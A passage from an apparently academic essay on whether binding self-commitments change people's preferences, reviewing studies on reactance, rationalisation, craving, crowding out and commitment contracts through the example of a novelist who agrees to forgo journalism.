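Some of the signatures were not mistakes, since just over half of those who took a contract to exercise more turned down one to exercise less, though even this group did not score higher on the second measure. People also sign less readily when their own money is at stake, and a writer giving up three years of income would probably think harder than a gym member offered $80. Still, the study makes it risky to infer from a signature what someone originally wanted. Someone who asks for release a month after signing may never have wanted the contract.

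### What would show that considered value had changed

All these models evaluate a binding by preferences that it does not affect. Gul and Pesendorfer measure the agent's welfare by her advance choice between menus. If their model implied that smokers should favour a higher cigarette tax and smokers voted against it, they would conclude that the model was wrong. But their formula does not let u depend on which menu she chose. Suppose that three years under the agreement reduce u(novel) from 5 to 1. The menu {novel} is then worth 5 by her values when she signed and 1 by her values three years later, and the formula does not determine which figure to use. Models in which preferences depend on the choice can describe this change, but evaluating the agreement with them still requires reconciling the same two standards.

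The formula helps distinguish this change from others. The table starts from the original numbers and shows how the novelist would view renewing the agreement after three years.

| After three years | {novel} | Both options | {journalism} | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 5 | 3 | 2 | Gains her 2 |
| Journalism no longer tempts her, v = 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Makes no difference |
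| She thinks less of journalism, u = 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | Gains her 2 |
| She cares less about the novel, u = 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Costs her 1 |

A new fear about money could also make her want to stay free, so her attitude to renewal alone would not identify the last case. Her choice between the two single-option menus is more informative, because neither menu contains an alternative that could tempt her. One could ask her to commit now to a month of only the novel or only journalism, starting six months later, when no commission is waiting on her desk. If she once chose the novel and now chooses journalism, u has probably changed.

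Even then, circumstances could explain the answer. Dean reports a warning from the economists Philipp Strack and Dmitry Taubinsky. Suppose people prefer apples to chocolate unless they are short of sugar, which happens half the time. Asked in advance, they all choose the apple, but when the snack arrives half of them switch to chocolate, although their preferences have not changed. Strack and Taubinsky show that such reversals rule out ordinary, consistent discounting only when people who preferred one option in advance always prefer the other later. By the same reasoning, the novelist's answer should count for more if she gives it whether she is rested or tired, and whether or not she has money in the bank.

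The strongest evidence would come from a randomized trial of writers who all wanted such an agreement. Researchers would grant it to half of them and ask everyone to choose between single-option months, once before the agreement began and again well after it ended. They would repeat the questions to average out careless answers, and make sure that both groups had the same information about their drafts and prospects. If the writers who had been bound now chose journalism in good conditions and bad, while the others still chose the novel, a fixed u could not produce that difference.

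Stigler and Becker could still explain the result without a change of taste, as they did with heroin addiction. On their approach, the writers might have a constant taste for absorbing work but find an hour on the novel less absorbing after three years. To compete with an explanation based on a change in u, this account has to predict something further, such as that a year of other work will restore the interest. If the writers spend that year on other work and still choose journalism, the case for a constant taste becomes very weak.

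## Whether a closed option is wanted less or more

The closest evidence to a trial of that kind comes from experiments in which psychologists close an option, or announce that it will close, and then ask people how much they want it. These experiments have found two opposite effects. In rationalisation, people come to think better of a restriction, or less of what it takes away, because the restriction is in force. In reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, a threatened or forbidden option becomes more attractive. In an early experiment, Brehm and his colleagues found that people rated a record as much more desirable once they learned that they could not choose it as a gift.

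### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, predicted that people would rationalise an absolute restriction, meaning one that is complete, certain and permanent, and react against one that is not. They based this on a difference between earlier studies. Research on rationalisation had mostly dealt with events that had happened or definitely would, whereas people in the reactance experiments usually had a way round the restriction, such as buying the record from a shop.

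In their first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The rest read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

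Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than the control group did (a standardised effect of 0.26, *p* = 0.04). Those who thought it might fail viewed them less favourably (−0.18, *p* = 0.06, just short of the usual threshold for significance). Both effects appeared only among students who drove often (0.41 and −0.40).

To test whether the students had only inferred that a law nobody opposed was a good one, the researchers asked 258 Americans about a ban on using a mobile phone while driving, and told half of them that the ban was planned for India. Americans who read that their own country would definitely ban the practice said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. Those who read that the ban might fail said it mattered more, even when the chance of failure was small. The Indian ban did not affect people's answers, although it should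 have if they were only judging the law's quality.

For the second study, Laurin and colleagues report three numerator degrees of freedom in comparisons of two groups, which normally have one. If the test values are right and only this number is wrong, two of the differences from the American control group are no longer significant, with *p* at about 0.06 for the certain ban and 0.10 for the very likely one. The differences between the American and Indian versions remain significant. The wider limitation is that participants in both studies read a short text and filled in a scale, and none had lived under the restriction.

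Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, went on to study real changes. She surveyed San Franciscans about a ban on plastic water bottles, people in Ontario about a smoking ban, and Americans about the presidency of Donald Trump. In each case, people rationalised the change more in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. She had preregistered one of the three studies, which means that she fixed its plan in advance. A few days is too short for most people to learn how a policy works in practice, so new information is an unlikely explanation. But when everyone in a place faces the change at once, it is hard to separate its effect from other events of the same week, such as the ceremony and news coverage of an inauguration. The shift may also vary between people and issues, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*

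The speed of the shift matters in judging whether preferences have changed, because an attitude that improves within days of a ban could presumably worsen within days of its repeal. If the novelist says in her first week that she never much liked magazine work, that is weak evidence of how she will feel when the agreement ends.

Reactance also seems to depend on whether an option is still within reach. Schumpe and Leander (2025), in *Rebels for a Reason*, connect the 2012 results with Brehm's theory of effort. In this theory, motivation to do something rises with its importance and difficulty but collapses once it becomes impossible. A restriction that nearly closes an option could therefore make it more tempting than leaving it open or closing it completely would.

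Schumpe and Leander also point out that two reviews, covering more than 50 years of research, still described reactance as puzzling. Communications researchers have measured it mainly through anger and the counterarguments people think of. A driver who says that phoning at the wheel has become more important to her may partly be expressing anger at the government, and that anger would not show that she wants to make more calls.

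### Choices that cannot be undone

In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught 64 Harvard students to take and print photographs. Each student made two prints of scenes that meant something to them and had to give one up. Some learned before choosing that their choice would be final, because the other print was about to go to England. Others had several days to swap.

About half of the students only predicted how they would feel. Of the rest, 25 gave usable ratings of how much they preferred one print to the other. After about three days, the students whose choice was final had grown fonder of the print they kept, compared with the one they gave up, than the students who could swap (*p* = 0.03). Only one student asked for a swap, and Gilbert and Ebert left her out of the analysis.

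The researchers asked again about 11 days after the choice, when nobody could swap anymore. The ratings had hardly changed, although the difference between the groups was now only marginally significant (*p* = 0.06). The students who only made predictions had expected no difference.

Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that students in this study who knew their choice was final may have chosen more carefully and ended up with a print they liked better from the start. In a second experiment, they therefore had 60 students rank nine art posters and then choose either their third or their fourth favourite to take home. The experimenter told the students only after they had chosen whether they could exchange the poster during the next month.

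Half of these students again made predictions. The others wrote about the posters for 15 minutes and ranked them a second time. Those whose choice was final ranked their poster an average of 0.71 places higher than before, while those who could exchange it ranked theirs 0.07 places lower (*p* = 0.05). The sample was only 29 people, and 12 of them had taken the poster they had just ranked lower. Either they had no strong preference between the two, or they chose for another reason, such as already owning an El Greco.

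Gilbert and Ebert suggest that people look for ways to like an outcome only once they know they cannot change it. A buyer who can return a small sports car keeps wondering whether it is too small, while an owner who is stuck with it learns to enjoy the snug fit. If this is right, an exit clause can make people less satisfied with what they chose, an effect they tend to overlook. When Gilbert and Ebert described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66 per cent wanted to be in the version that let them change their minds, which had left participants less satisfied.

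The experiments bear on how the novelist ranks the options. Making the choice final strengthened the students' preference for the option they still had over the one they had lost. Elster would call this adaptation. The photography study could not have shown overadaptation, because the students had only one print left to rank.

### Craving when smoking is impossible

Cigarettes are a better test of strong desires than a poster, and some smokers regularly go through periods when they cannot smoke. If craving comes from a lack of nicotine, it should grow with each hour since the last cigarette. If it depends on expecting a cigarette, it should be low when the smoker expects none and rise as the next one approaches.

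Orthodox Jews do not smoke on the Sabbath, from sundown Friday to sundown Saturday. Dar and Frenk (2010), in *Can one puff really make an adolescent addicted to nicotine?*, describe a study in which religious smokers reported no craving on Saturday morning, after a night without cigarettes, but strong craving on a workday when they smoked freely. The 20 heavy smokers in the study also spent one workday without cigarettes, and they craved them more that day than on the Sabbath. HospiMedica's *Cigarette Cravings May Result from Habit, Not Addiction* reports that craving was very low on the morning of the Sabbath and then rose.

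*Nicotine Addiction and Withdrawal among Orthodox Jews* (Munter, Brivik and colleagues, 2017) found that Orthodox men who smoked reported little craving and few withdrawal symptoms on the Sabbath. Weaker addiction does not seem to explain this, because the Orthodox men and a non-Orthodox comparison group were both strongly addicted and had similar craving after a night without smoking on a weekday. The effect also seems to extend beyond nicotine. According to an abstract published by the Israeli Medical Association, Sabbath observers had fewer adverse reactions to going without mobile devices on the Sabbath than on a weekday.

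But the Sabbath differs from other days in more than the absence of cigarettes. The smokers are not at work, probably see fewer people smoking, and have a religious reason to abstain that may make the day easier. They also answered from memory and may have been reluctant to admit wanting a cigarette on a holy day.

Fewer of these things change when flight attendants who smoke are compared across flights. Dar and his colleagues found that attendants' craving depended more on how soon the plane would land than on how long they had gone without smoking. The two are hard to separate on a single flight, because each hour in the air both lengthens the abstinence and brings the landing nearer, so the researchers compared short and long flights. HospiMedica reports that craving was as high at the end of a short flight as at the end of a long one, which is hard to explain by nicotine alone.

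*The role of impulsivity and perceived availability on cue-elicited craving for alcohol* reports an experiment that varied whether about 75 social drinkers expected to drink at the end of the session. With alcohol in front of them, those who expected to drink craved it more than those who did not. The difference was not significant when there was only water.

Other evidence shows that deprivation also affects craving. According to the US Surgeon General's 2010 report, withdrawal symptoms typically begin within a few hours and peak within a week. Dar and Frenk (2011), in *If the data contradict the theory, throw out the data*, dispute this, arguing that the report does not link the symptoms to falling nicotine levels. In *The effect of nicotine patches on craving in the brain*, smokers who had gone without cigarettes craved them more than smokers who had not. However, people in laboratory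 studies can usually smoke after the session, so they are often both deprived and expecting a cigarette soon. The review *Cigarette Cravings, Impulsivity, and the Brain* reports that abstinence and the expectation of smoking both affect how the brain responds to smoking cues.

HealthDay's *Smoking cues increase craving as abstinence lengthens* describes a study in which smokers abstained for 7 or 35 days. Their everyday craving subsided, but when shown smoking cues, those who had abstained for 35 days felt more craving than those who had abstained for 7. *Naturalistic Tobacco Retail Exposure and Smoking Outcomes in Adults Who Smoke Cigarettes* reports that smokers also felt slightly more craving outside the laboratory on days when they came across more tobacco shops than usual.

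In *Tobacco craving and withdrawal symptoms in psychiatric patients*, craving fell among patients who went 26 hours without smoking and stayed high among those who relapsed. But people whose craving falls for other reasons may find it easier to abstain, so this does not show that abstaining reduces craving.

Expected availability seems to explain much of how craving varies within a day, though deprivation and cues also contribute. Craving can vary in this way without any change in how much a person values smoking. Observant smokers abstain for a day every week, often for years, but the Orthodox men in Munter and colleagues' study were as addicted as the others. This suggests that repeatedly closing an option for a day is not enough to remove the taste for it.

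The novelist should therefore not take too much reassurance from a quiet year without journalism, since she may be calm only because she expects no commissions. She would learn more from how she feels in the last month of the agreement.

### What dissonance can explain

Psychologists often explain rationalisation by cognitive dissonance, and Elster explained sour grapes the same way. On this theory, people feel discomfort when their actions and attitudes conflict, and they relieve it by changing the attitude, for example by deciding that they like what they have already chosen. Elster's account therefore depends partly on how strong the evidence for dissonance is.

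Much of that evidence comes from the free-choice design. People rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating typically rises and the rejected item's falls, which seems to show that choosing changes preferences. Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that the ratings could shift this way even if preferences stayed the same, because ratings are imprecise and a choice can reveal a preference that the first rating missed.

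Suppose a woman's real liking for two prints is 7 and 5, but she is distracted and rates both at 6. She will probably choose the print she likes better. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be closer to 7 and 5. They will then differ by about 2, even though her liking for each print has not changed.

This criticism applies to Gilbert and Ebert's photography study, where students knew in advance whether their choice was final. If those with a final choice thought harder, their choices would have revealed more about their real preferences, and their later ratings would have moved further. The criticism applies much less to the poster experiment, because all the students chose before learning whether they could exchange. Any movement caused by imprecise rankings should therefore be about the same in both groups. The difference between the groups must then come from finality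 or chance, and with 29 people chance remains a serious possibility.

In induced compliance, another standard design, people act against their views, for example by writing an essay against their own position. According to dissonance theory, those who feel free to refuse should change their attitudes more, because they cannot blame anyone else for what they did. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference in attitudes between those with a strong sense of choice and those without. Both groups differed from people who had written on a neutral subject.

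Sleegers and colleagues (2024), who worked on the replication, agree in *When replication fails* that it does not disprove dissonance theory, because it tested only one design. But that design is especially relevant to self-binding. Someone who binds herself has chosen freely, and dissonance theory gave a reason to expect she would adapt more than someone under an imposed limit. The replication makes that reason much weaker. Gilbert and Ebert had already noted that the theory could account for either result in their experiments, since final choices are more certain but reversible ones feel freer.

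The essays still seem to have influenced the people who wrote them, whether or not they felt free to refuse. Explaining the agreement to friends might similarly lead the novelist to believe her own arguments. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) describes people who act, then invent beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational, and often adopt them. Caring a great deal about the novel would have made it rational to give up three years of income. Rationalising the agreement could therefore strengthen her original aim as well as lower her opinion of magazines.

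### When another goal can take its place

Whether people want a closed option less or more may depend on the available substitutes as well as on certainty. Welsch (2004), in *Adaptation of Tastes to Constraints*, analyses a model in which people adjust the weights they attach to their goals when a goal becomes easier or harder to attain. They may give a harder goal less weight, as in sour grapes, or more weight, which Welsch calls overcompensating. Which they do depends on how easily other goals can substitute for it. If the substitutes are good enough, people give the harder goal no weight at all.

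A simple model reproduces these results. Suppose a person has two goals and divides her time between them. She attains *x*₁ of one and *x*₂ of the other, and gives them weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add up to 1. Her satisfaction is

U = [(w₁x₁)^ρ + (w₂x₂)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines how well one goal makes up for the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is higher when the goals are better substitutes. Let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be how much of each goal she attains per hour. If her weights drift to whatever gives her the most satisfaction, and σ is below 2, they settle at

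w₁/w₂ = (a₁/a₂)^((σ − 1)/(2 − σ))

If the goals are equally easy to attain, each gets a weight of 0.5. The table shows what happens when a restriction makes one goal half as easy to attain as the other.

| Elasticity of substitution, σ | Weight on the harder goal | Weight on the easier goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 (good substitutes) | 0.33 | 0.67 |
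| 2 or more | 0 | 1 |

When two goals are good substitutes, a person does best by concentrating on the easier one, and caring about it more makes her success there more satisfying. When they are poor substitutes, doing well at one cannot make up for doing badly at the other, so her satisfaction depends mostly on the goal where she is doing worse. She then gains by caring more about that goal, which makes the little she attains there count for more.

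Suppose the novelist wants both to have readers this year and to finish her book, and the agreement makes it harder for her to get readers. If a good day's writing satisfies her almost as much as seeing her name in print, she will care less about being read and more about the book. Otherwise, she will care more about being read and less about the book, and the agreement will weaken her desire to finish it even though it never made the book harder to write.

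That result depends on the weights adding up to 1, so that caring more about one goal means caring less about the other. A person might instead come to care more about both. The model also assumes that tastes adjust to increase satisfaction, which is part of what the experiments are meant to establish. The model is more useful as a source of predictions, such as that people who lose an option should miss it less if they have something else that serves the same purpose.

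Schumpe and Leander make a similar prediction about reactance. They recommend offering people another way to reach the same goal instead of telling them to stop. In one experiment they cite, researchers reduced thrill-seekers' willingness to support political violence by giving them a peaceful but exciting way to pursue their cause. The novelist might likewise do better if she could read chapters aloud to an audience once a month.

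They also offer an explanation of why forbidden things attract people. The worse ice cream seems for a diet, they argue, the better it seems as a way to enjoy food. If so, signing an agreement not to do journalism might make journalism more appealing by marking it as harmful to the book. The evidence for this is still thin. In a pilot study they mention, pointing out the harm in a behaviour made loosely committed people less willing to do it and highly committed people more willing.

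### Limits people choose for themselves

In most of these experiments, somebody else imposed the limit. This matters most for reactance, which Brehm described as an effort to win back a threatened freedom. A driver can resent a government for its restriction, but the novelist wrote her own, so she may feel no threat to her freedom at first. By her second year, she may see the agreement as the work of a younger self who did not know how hard it would be, or resent the publisher who enforces it.

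Self-chosen limits also tend to be less absolute than laws. The Denver doctors could give notice, and the novelist's agreement is temporary. Laurin and colleagues define a restriction as non-absolute if it is temporary or might not hold, so people should react against these limits. But they tested only uncertainty about whether a law would pass. Nobody in their studies faced a restriction that was certain to begin and end, or one they could leave after a delay.

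Sabbath-observant smokers and photography students come closer to self-binding. The smokers accept the rule as their own, although many grew up with it and everyone around them shares it. The students chose which print to give up, but the experimenter decided whether the choice was final. These cases make it plausible that people can adapt to a limit they have accepted. They cannot show whether choosing the limit makes adaptation stronger or weaker, because nobody compared people who chose a limit with similar people who had the same limit imposed on them.

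The studies of laws can't show whether basic preferences changed, because they measured only what people said while a restriction was pending or had just begun. The photography study comes closest to testing for a lasting change, because by the eleventh day both groups were in the same position and the difference between them remained. But it concerned liking for one print over another, and Gilbert and Ebert did not offer the lost print again to see who would take it. The Sabbath restriction, by contrast, ends every week, and the smokers go back to smoking.

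All these studies also measured attitudes to the restriction or to the option it closed. Laurin and colleagues asked drivers how much using a phone at the wheel mattered to them, but not whether they had come to care more or less about road safety. Similarly, a study of how much the novelist misses journalism would not show whether she had come to care more or less about her book.

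## When the rule replaces the reason for it

A binding commitment usually gives a person a second reason for something she already had a reason to do. The novelist turns down magazine work because she wants to finish her book. Once she has signed the agreement, she also turns it down because she would face a penalty for breaking it. The second reason may leave the first unchanged, weaken it, strengthen it or replace it. If it replaced the first, she could fully keep the agreement while caring less and less about the book.

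Crowding out occurs when an outside reward, penalty or rule weakens a person's own motive for an act. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a review of the subject by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), opens with a recollection of Schelling's. When he was a young official in Washington in the early 1950s, he and his colleagues came in on Saturdays without complaint, because the work was important and made them feel important. Then the president ordered overtime pay for Saturdays, and the Saturday meetings almost disappeared. The officials who called the meetings may have just been reluctant to run up an overtime bill, so the story does not show that anybody's sense of purpose had weakened.

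### A fine for late parents

The best-known field evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in the first half of 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and the parents' contract did not mention what would happen if they came late. In practice, a teacher waited with the child.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of week 5, six of the centres, picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who came more than ten minutes late. That was a little under $3, at a time when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four carried on as before. At the start of week 17, the six centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

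The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre per week, worked out from the researchers' weekly counts. A centre had about 34 children.

| Weeks | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8, first month of the fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16, rest of the fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled under the fine, and it did not fall when the fine ended.

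Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for the increase in lateness. The first is crowding out. Parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them pay instead. In the second, nobody's motives change. At first, parents do not know how the owner will react to lateness. A strict owner might expel the child, while a mild one would at most charge a fine, so parents limit their lateness to avoid finding out which kind they have. When the owner announces a small fine, they conclude that she is mild. Coming late is worth more to them than 10 shekels, so they do it more often, testing her over the first few weeks. After the fine ends, they still believe that she is mild and keep coming late.

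The explanation based on motives fits the last four weeks less well. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents follow two social norms, accepting free help with restraint and buying as much of a service as they like. On this account, the fine made the teacher's extra time a service that parents were paying for. Once the fine was removed, her time was free again, so parents should have gone back to restraint. To explain why they did not, the researchers add a third norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity." They concede that needing three norms to explain three facts is not ideal, and say they cannot tell from their data which of the two explanations is right.

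The explanation based on beliefs seems better, because a single assumption covers both the rise in lateness and its persistence. Lateness might also have persisted because one more late parent hardly matters to a teacher who is already waiting for several others. In either case, the parents' concern for the teacher could have been the same in June as in January, but the study recorded only their arrival times and did not measure that concern.

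A person who binds herself can come to treat the penalty as a price, even though she doesn't learn from it how strict somebody else is. Suppose the novelist's agreement let her take a commission in any month if she gave £200 to charity. She might then take one every month and feel that the donation made up for it, whereas without that clause she would feel each time that she had neglected the book.

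### Motives under an incentive and after it

In the fifty experiments that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes reviewed, people could help others at some cost to themselves, for example by paying into a common fund. The reviewers wanted to know whether incentives simply add to the motives that people already have. Leaving aside what a person gains directly from the act, their model gives the strength of her reasons for it as

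s + λ(1 + c + ms)

Here *s* is the size of the incentive and λ is her own motive without an incentive. The mere presence of an incentive changes that motive by a proportion *c*, and each unit of incentive changes it by a further proportion *m*. If *c* and *m* are both zero, the incentive adds to the motive without changing it. If they are negative, the incentive crowds the motive out.

Suppose the novelist's own motive to write is worth 5, *c* is −0.4 and *m* is zero. A penalty worth 3 gives a total of 3 + (5 × 0.6) = 6, so she works harder than she did before signing, although her own motive has fallen from 5 to 3. A penalty worth 1 gives a total of 4, so she works less than before, as the parents seemed to do. She could see that the smaller penalty had failed, but with the larger one she would have no reason to suspect a problem until the agreement ended.

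Something like this happened in an experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala with 192 German students. Without a bonus, the students contributed an average of 37 units to a common fund, when pure self-interest would have led them to give 25. With a large bonus for the highest contributor, they gave 53, when self-interest would have led them to give 50. The part of their contributions that self-interest could not explain fell from 12 units to 3.

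How people behave after an incentive ends depends on whether their original motive recovers. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate this with their own eating habits. They live in Italy and eat much more pasta than they did in Colombia and the United States. If they moved back and still wanted pasta, Italy would have changed their tastes, but if they went back to potatoes, it would have affected only what they felt like eating there.

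Some of the experiments continued after the incentive had ended. In one by Josef Falkinger and colleagues, students who had been under a scheme of rewards and penalties contributed 26 per cent less than students who had never been under it. In another, researchers imposed a minimum contribution for four rounds and then lifted it, and contributions fell to 20 per cent below their starting level. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes count these as signs of a lasting change in preferences, but accept that other explanations are usually possible. They compare acquiring a new preference to acquiring an accent, which takes longer than the few hours that a laboratory session lasts at most.

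Nearly a third of the fifty studies found that incentives strengthened people's motives. This happened more often in games with larger groups, and sometimes when the players had a say in the rule. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld told 102 Swiss students that anyone who contributed too little would pay a mild penalty. The penalty made no significant difference when the experimenter imposed it, but the students complied much more when they had voted for it.

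That seems encouraging for people who bind themselves, and there are other reasons to expect less crowding out among them. Crowding out is commonly caused by people learning something unwelcome about whoever set the incentive. In an experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, people playing employees did less work when their employer insisted on a minimum, and most took the minimum as a sign of distrust. The novelist has no employer to distrust her, but the vote may have worked by showing each student that the others disapproved of shirking, which a person acting alone doesn't get to see. She may even take her own signature as proof that she cannot rely on herself.

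### What lasted after self-chosen contracts

The closest evidence comes from a trial with 2,000 smokers on Mindanao in the Philippines, reported in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010). A local bank offered 781 of them, chosen at random, an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Savers then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the deposits of those who failed to charity. Eighty-three people signed up and deposited an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes over the six months.

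At the six-month test, smokers who received the offer were 3.3 to 5.8 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, depending on what one assumes about people who were not tested. Six months later, when nobody had money at stake, the bank gave a surprise test. The difference was still 3.4 to 5.7 points, against an average pass rate of about 9 to 15 per cent. These estimates only just reach the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

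The averages conceal how much individual results changed among the 83 who signed. Twenty-nine passed at six months, but only 14 of them passed again at twelve, along with 7 who had failed the first time. About half of those who kept to the contract therefore did not stay off cigarettes, or at least could not be shown to have done so.

In *Incentives, Commitments and Habit Formation in Exercise*, Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2012) studied 1,000 employees at the headquarters of a large American company. They offered some employees $10 per visit to the company gym, up to three times a week, for four weeks. Afterwards, half of this group could stake their own money on continuing to use the gym for the next two months. If they failed, the money went to charity.

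Attendance at a company gym doubled while employees were paid to go. Among those offered only the payments, a quarter of the increase remained in the first month after the payments ended, and most of that was gone by the second. Those who could also sign a commitment contract kept half of the increase during the two contract months, although only 12 per cent of them signed. The group offered the contract still attended more than the control group a year after the payments ended. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor report in the journal version of the study, *Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise*, that they could still detect the effect several years later.

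People who were offered the contracts did better than the control group even after the money was no longer at stake, which counts against the idea that staking money badly damaged their own wish to quit or exercise. The contracts could still have weakened that wish if something else, such as habit, more than made up for the loss.

A habit is a tendency to repeat an act in familiar surroundings without much thought. Habit could explain the gym results, since two more months of visits give a routine longer to form. Testing whether choosing the contract also mattered would require a group that simply received payments for those two extra months. Among smokers, six months without nicotine may also have weakened the craving. A smoker's beliefs may have changed too, because after six months without cigarettes she has learned that she can manage it. Whether her craving or her beliefs changed, she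 might care about her health as much as before.

Three years after the offer, Giné and colleagues interviewed three of the people who had signed the contract. Two had given up smoking for good. Both thought they had been ready to quit and would have done so eventually, which suggests that the contract helped with an existing aim instead of creating a new one. The third worked in a go-go bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. She had resisted for fear of losing her savings, stayed off cigarettes for a year, and then relapsed, but she still had a tentative plan to quit. She seems to have kept her original aim after the contract ended and she started smoking again, so her smoking would be a poor guide to what she wanted.

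Three interviews that rely on memory are too few to settle the matter. Before making the offer, Giné and colleagues asked all the smokers whether they wanted to quit, and 73 per cent of those about to receive it said they wanted to at some point in their lives. But they report no later answers for comparison. Royer and colleagues describe two surveys of employees, both finished before the contract period began. None of the studies described so far measured people's original aim before, during and after a binding commitment they had chosen.

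### Rules that need no enforcer

A smoker whose contract to quit has ended can smoke without losing money. She may still refuse a cigarette because she has made it a rule never to smoke. This rule is not precommitment in Elster's sense, since every option remains open to her, but a binding commitment may leave a person with such a rule after it ends.

In *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, Ainslie (2012) explains how a rule can hold without an enforcer. His explanation relies on the grouping of choices that kept Elster pedalling uphill. If a person regards today's choice as a test case that predicts what she will do in similar situations later, then by giving in she loses both the reward for resisting today and her grounds for expecting the later rewards. Ainslie compares her position to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating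 once but all do better if everyone cooperates. The players are the same person at different times, and each has a reason to cooperate as long as she thinks that doing so makes the next one more likely to cooperate.

On this account, the person can think about the temptation and still refuse it, because refusing is the better bargain. In Verbeek's account of plans that resist reconsideration, she has to avoid thinking about it.

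Such a rule can become very rigid. Elster gives the example of a man who walks miles in a blizzard for a toothbrush. One night without brushing would do his teeth almost no harm. But if he believes one missed night will lead to many, the walk also protects his brushing on all the later nights.

The discounting rule used earlier can reproduce this. As before, every six periods the agent can take 3 at once or wait three periods for 10. Suppose that, for today's choice only, waiting will bring 2 instead of 10. Even a perfectly patient person would take the 3. If she thinks that today's choice will also settle the next four, taking the small rewards is worth about 3.94 and waiting about 2.94, so she makes an exception and takes the 3. If she thinks it will settle the next twelve, the figures are about 4.44 and 4.49, so she waits, giving up 3 today for 2 three periods later.

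She would do better still if she could take the 3 today and wait on every other occasion. She keeps the rule only because she believes one exception will lead to others, so her attachment to it is still a derived preference, even when keeping it looks absurd.

The novelist might at first turn down each commission because it would take time from the book. She then notices that every commission seems short and harmless on its own, so she adopts a general rule against magazine work and treats each refusal as a sign that she will manage the next. She comes to see even a phone call from an editor as a threat to the whole book.

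Next, she becomes suspicious of her own reasons for making exceptions. Ainslie observes that people often give in to temptation because they have found a loophole in their resolution. The novelist has good reason to guard against this, and the safest way is to stop asking whether a particular commission would help the book. But that question connected the rule to its purpose, so without it she is less likely to notice if the book no longer needs the rule.

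Finally, she may become so proud of her record that breaking the rule would feel like a failure even if it helped the book. She would then want to keep the rule for its own sake, and might refuse the magazine's offer of a month in the city where her novel is set.

Bargaining between present and future choices does not explain this last step. An agent who bargains this way keeps her rule because she wants the later rewards. If the larger rewards fell in value from 10 to 3, she would have no reason to wait, however many choices she grouped together. A rule based only on this bargain should therefore collapse once she no longer wants what it protects. If she still keeps it, she must have become attached to it in some other way, perhaps through pride or her self-image. That is plausible, but neither the deposit trial nor the gym trial tested for it.

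The magazine's offer would be a fair test for the novelist only if she was sure she would go back to refusing commissions afterwards. Otherwise she might turn the offer down to avoid setting a precedent, which would still protect the book.

### How to measure the aim

The trial of writers proposed earlier would show whether people ranked their options differently after a binding precommitment. To find out whether a rule had replaced the reason for it, researchers would also have to track the aim separately from the rule and create situations in which the rule no longer served that aim.

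Exercise would be a practical subject for an experiment. Researchers could recruit people who want to get fitter and who ask for a contract requiring three gym visits a week for six months. They would randomly assign a third of the participants to receive the contract, a third to receive payments designed to produce about as many visits, with no penalty for missing any, and a third to receive nothing. Comparing the first two groups would help separate the effect of being bound from the effect of six months' exercise.

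To measure the aim, researchers could ask everyone how much money they would give up for fitness coaching in any sport they liked, starting in two months. Gym visits would be a bad measure, because the contract affects them directly. Researchers would ask before the contract, halfway through it, at the end, and six and twelve months later. Each time, a few participants picked at random would get what they had chosen, so that everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

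After the contract ended, the researchers would run three more tests. They would close the gym for a month, give everyone accurate information about the benefits of exercise, and have a trusted coach tell some participants that a week's rest would do more for their fitness than going to the gym. The table shows the results one would expect from people who had been under the contract, depending on what had lasted.

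| What has lasted | The gym closes | Everyone gets accurate information | The coach advises rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of going to the gym | They mostly stop exercising | They still go more than the other groups | They rest once they think about it |
| A belief that exercise does more good | They exercise elsewhere | The difference between the groups shrinks | They rest |
| A stronger wish to be fit | They exercise elsewhere | They still exercise more than the other groups | They rest |
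| Attachment to the rule | They look for another gym | They still go more than the other groups | They go anyway |

The answers about coaching would show whether the aim had weakened at the same time. The clearest case of a rule replacing its reason would be someone who went to the gym against the coach's advice and would now give up much less for coaching than she would have before the contract.

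The trial would have to be large. Only 11 or 12 per cent of people accepted a contract in both field trials, so finding 900 volunteers might mean approaching nearly 8,000. Researchers would also need to wait until the end to question some participants in each group, because asking people every few months how much they want to be fit could itself sustain that wish.

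## How to judge a binding that changes the judge

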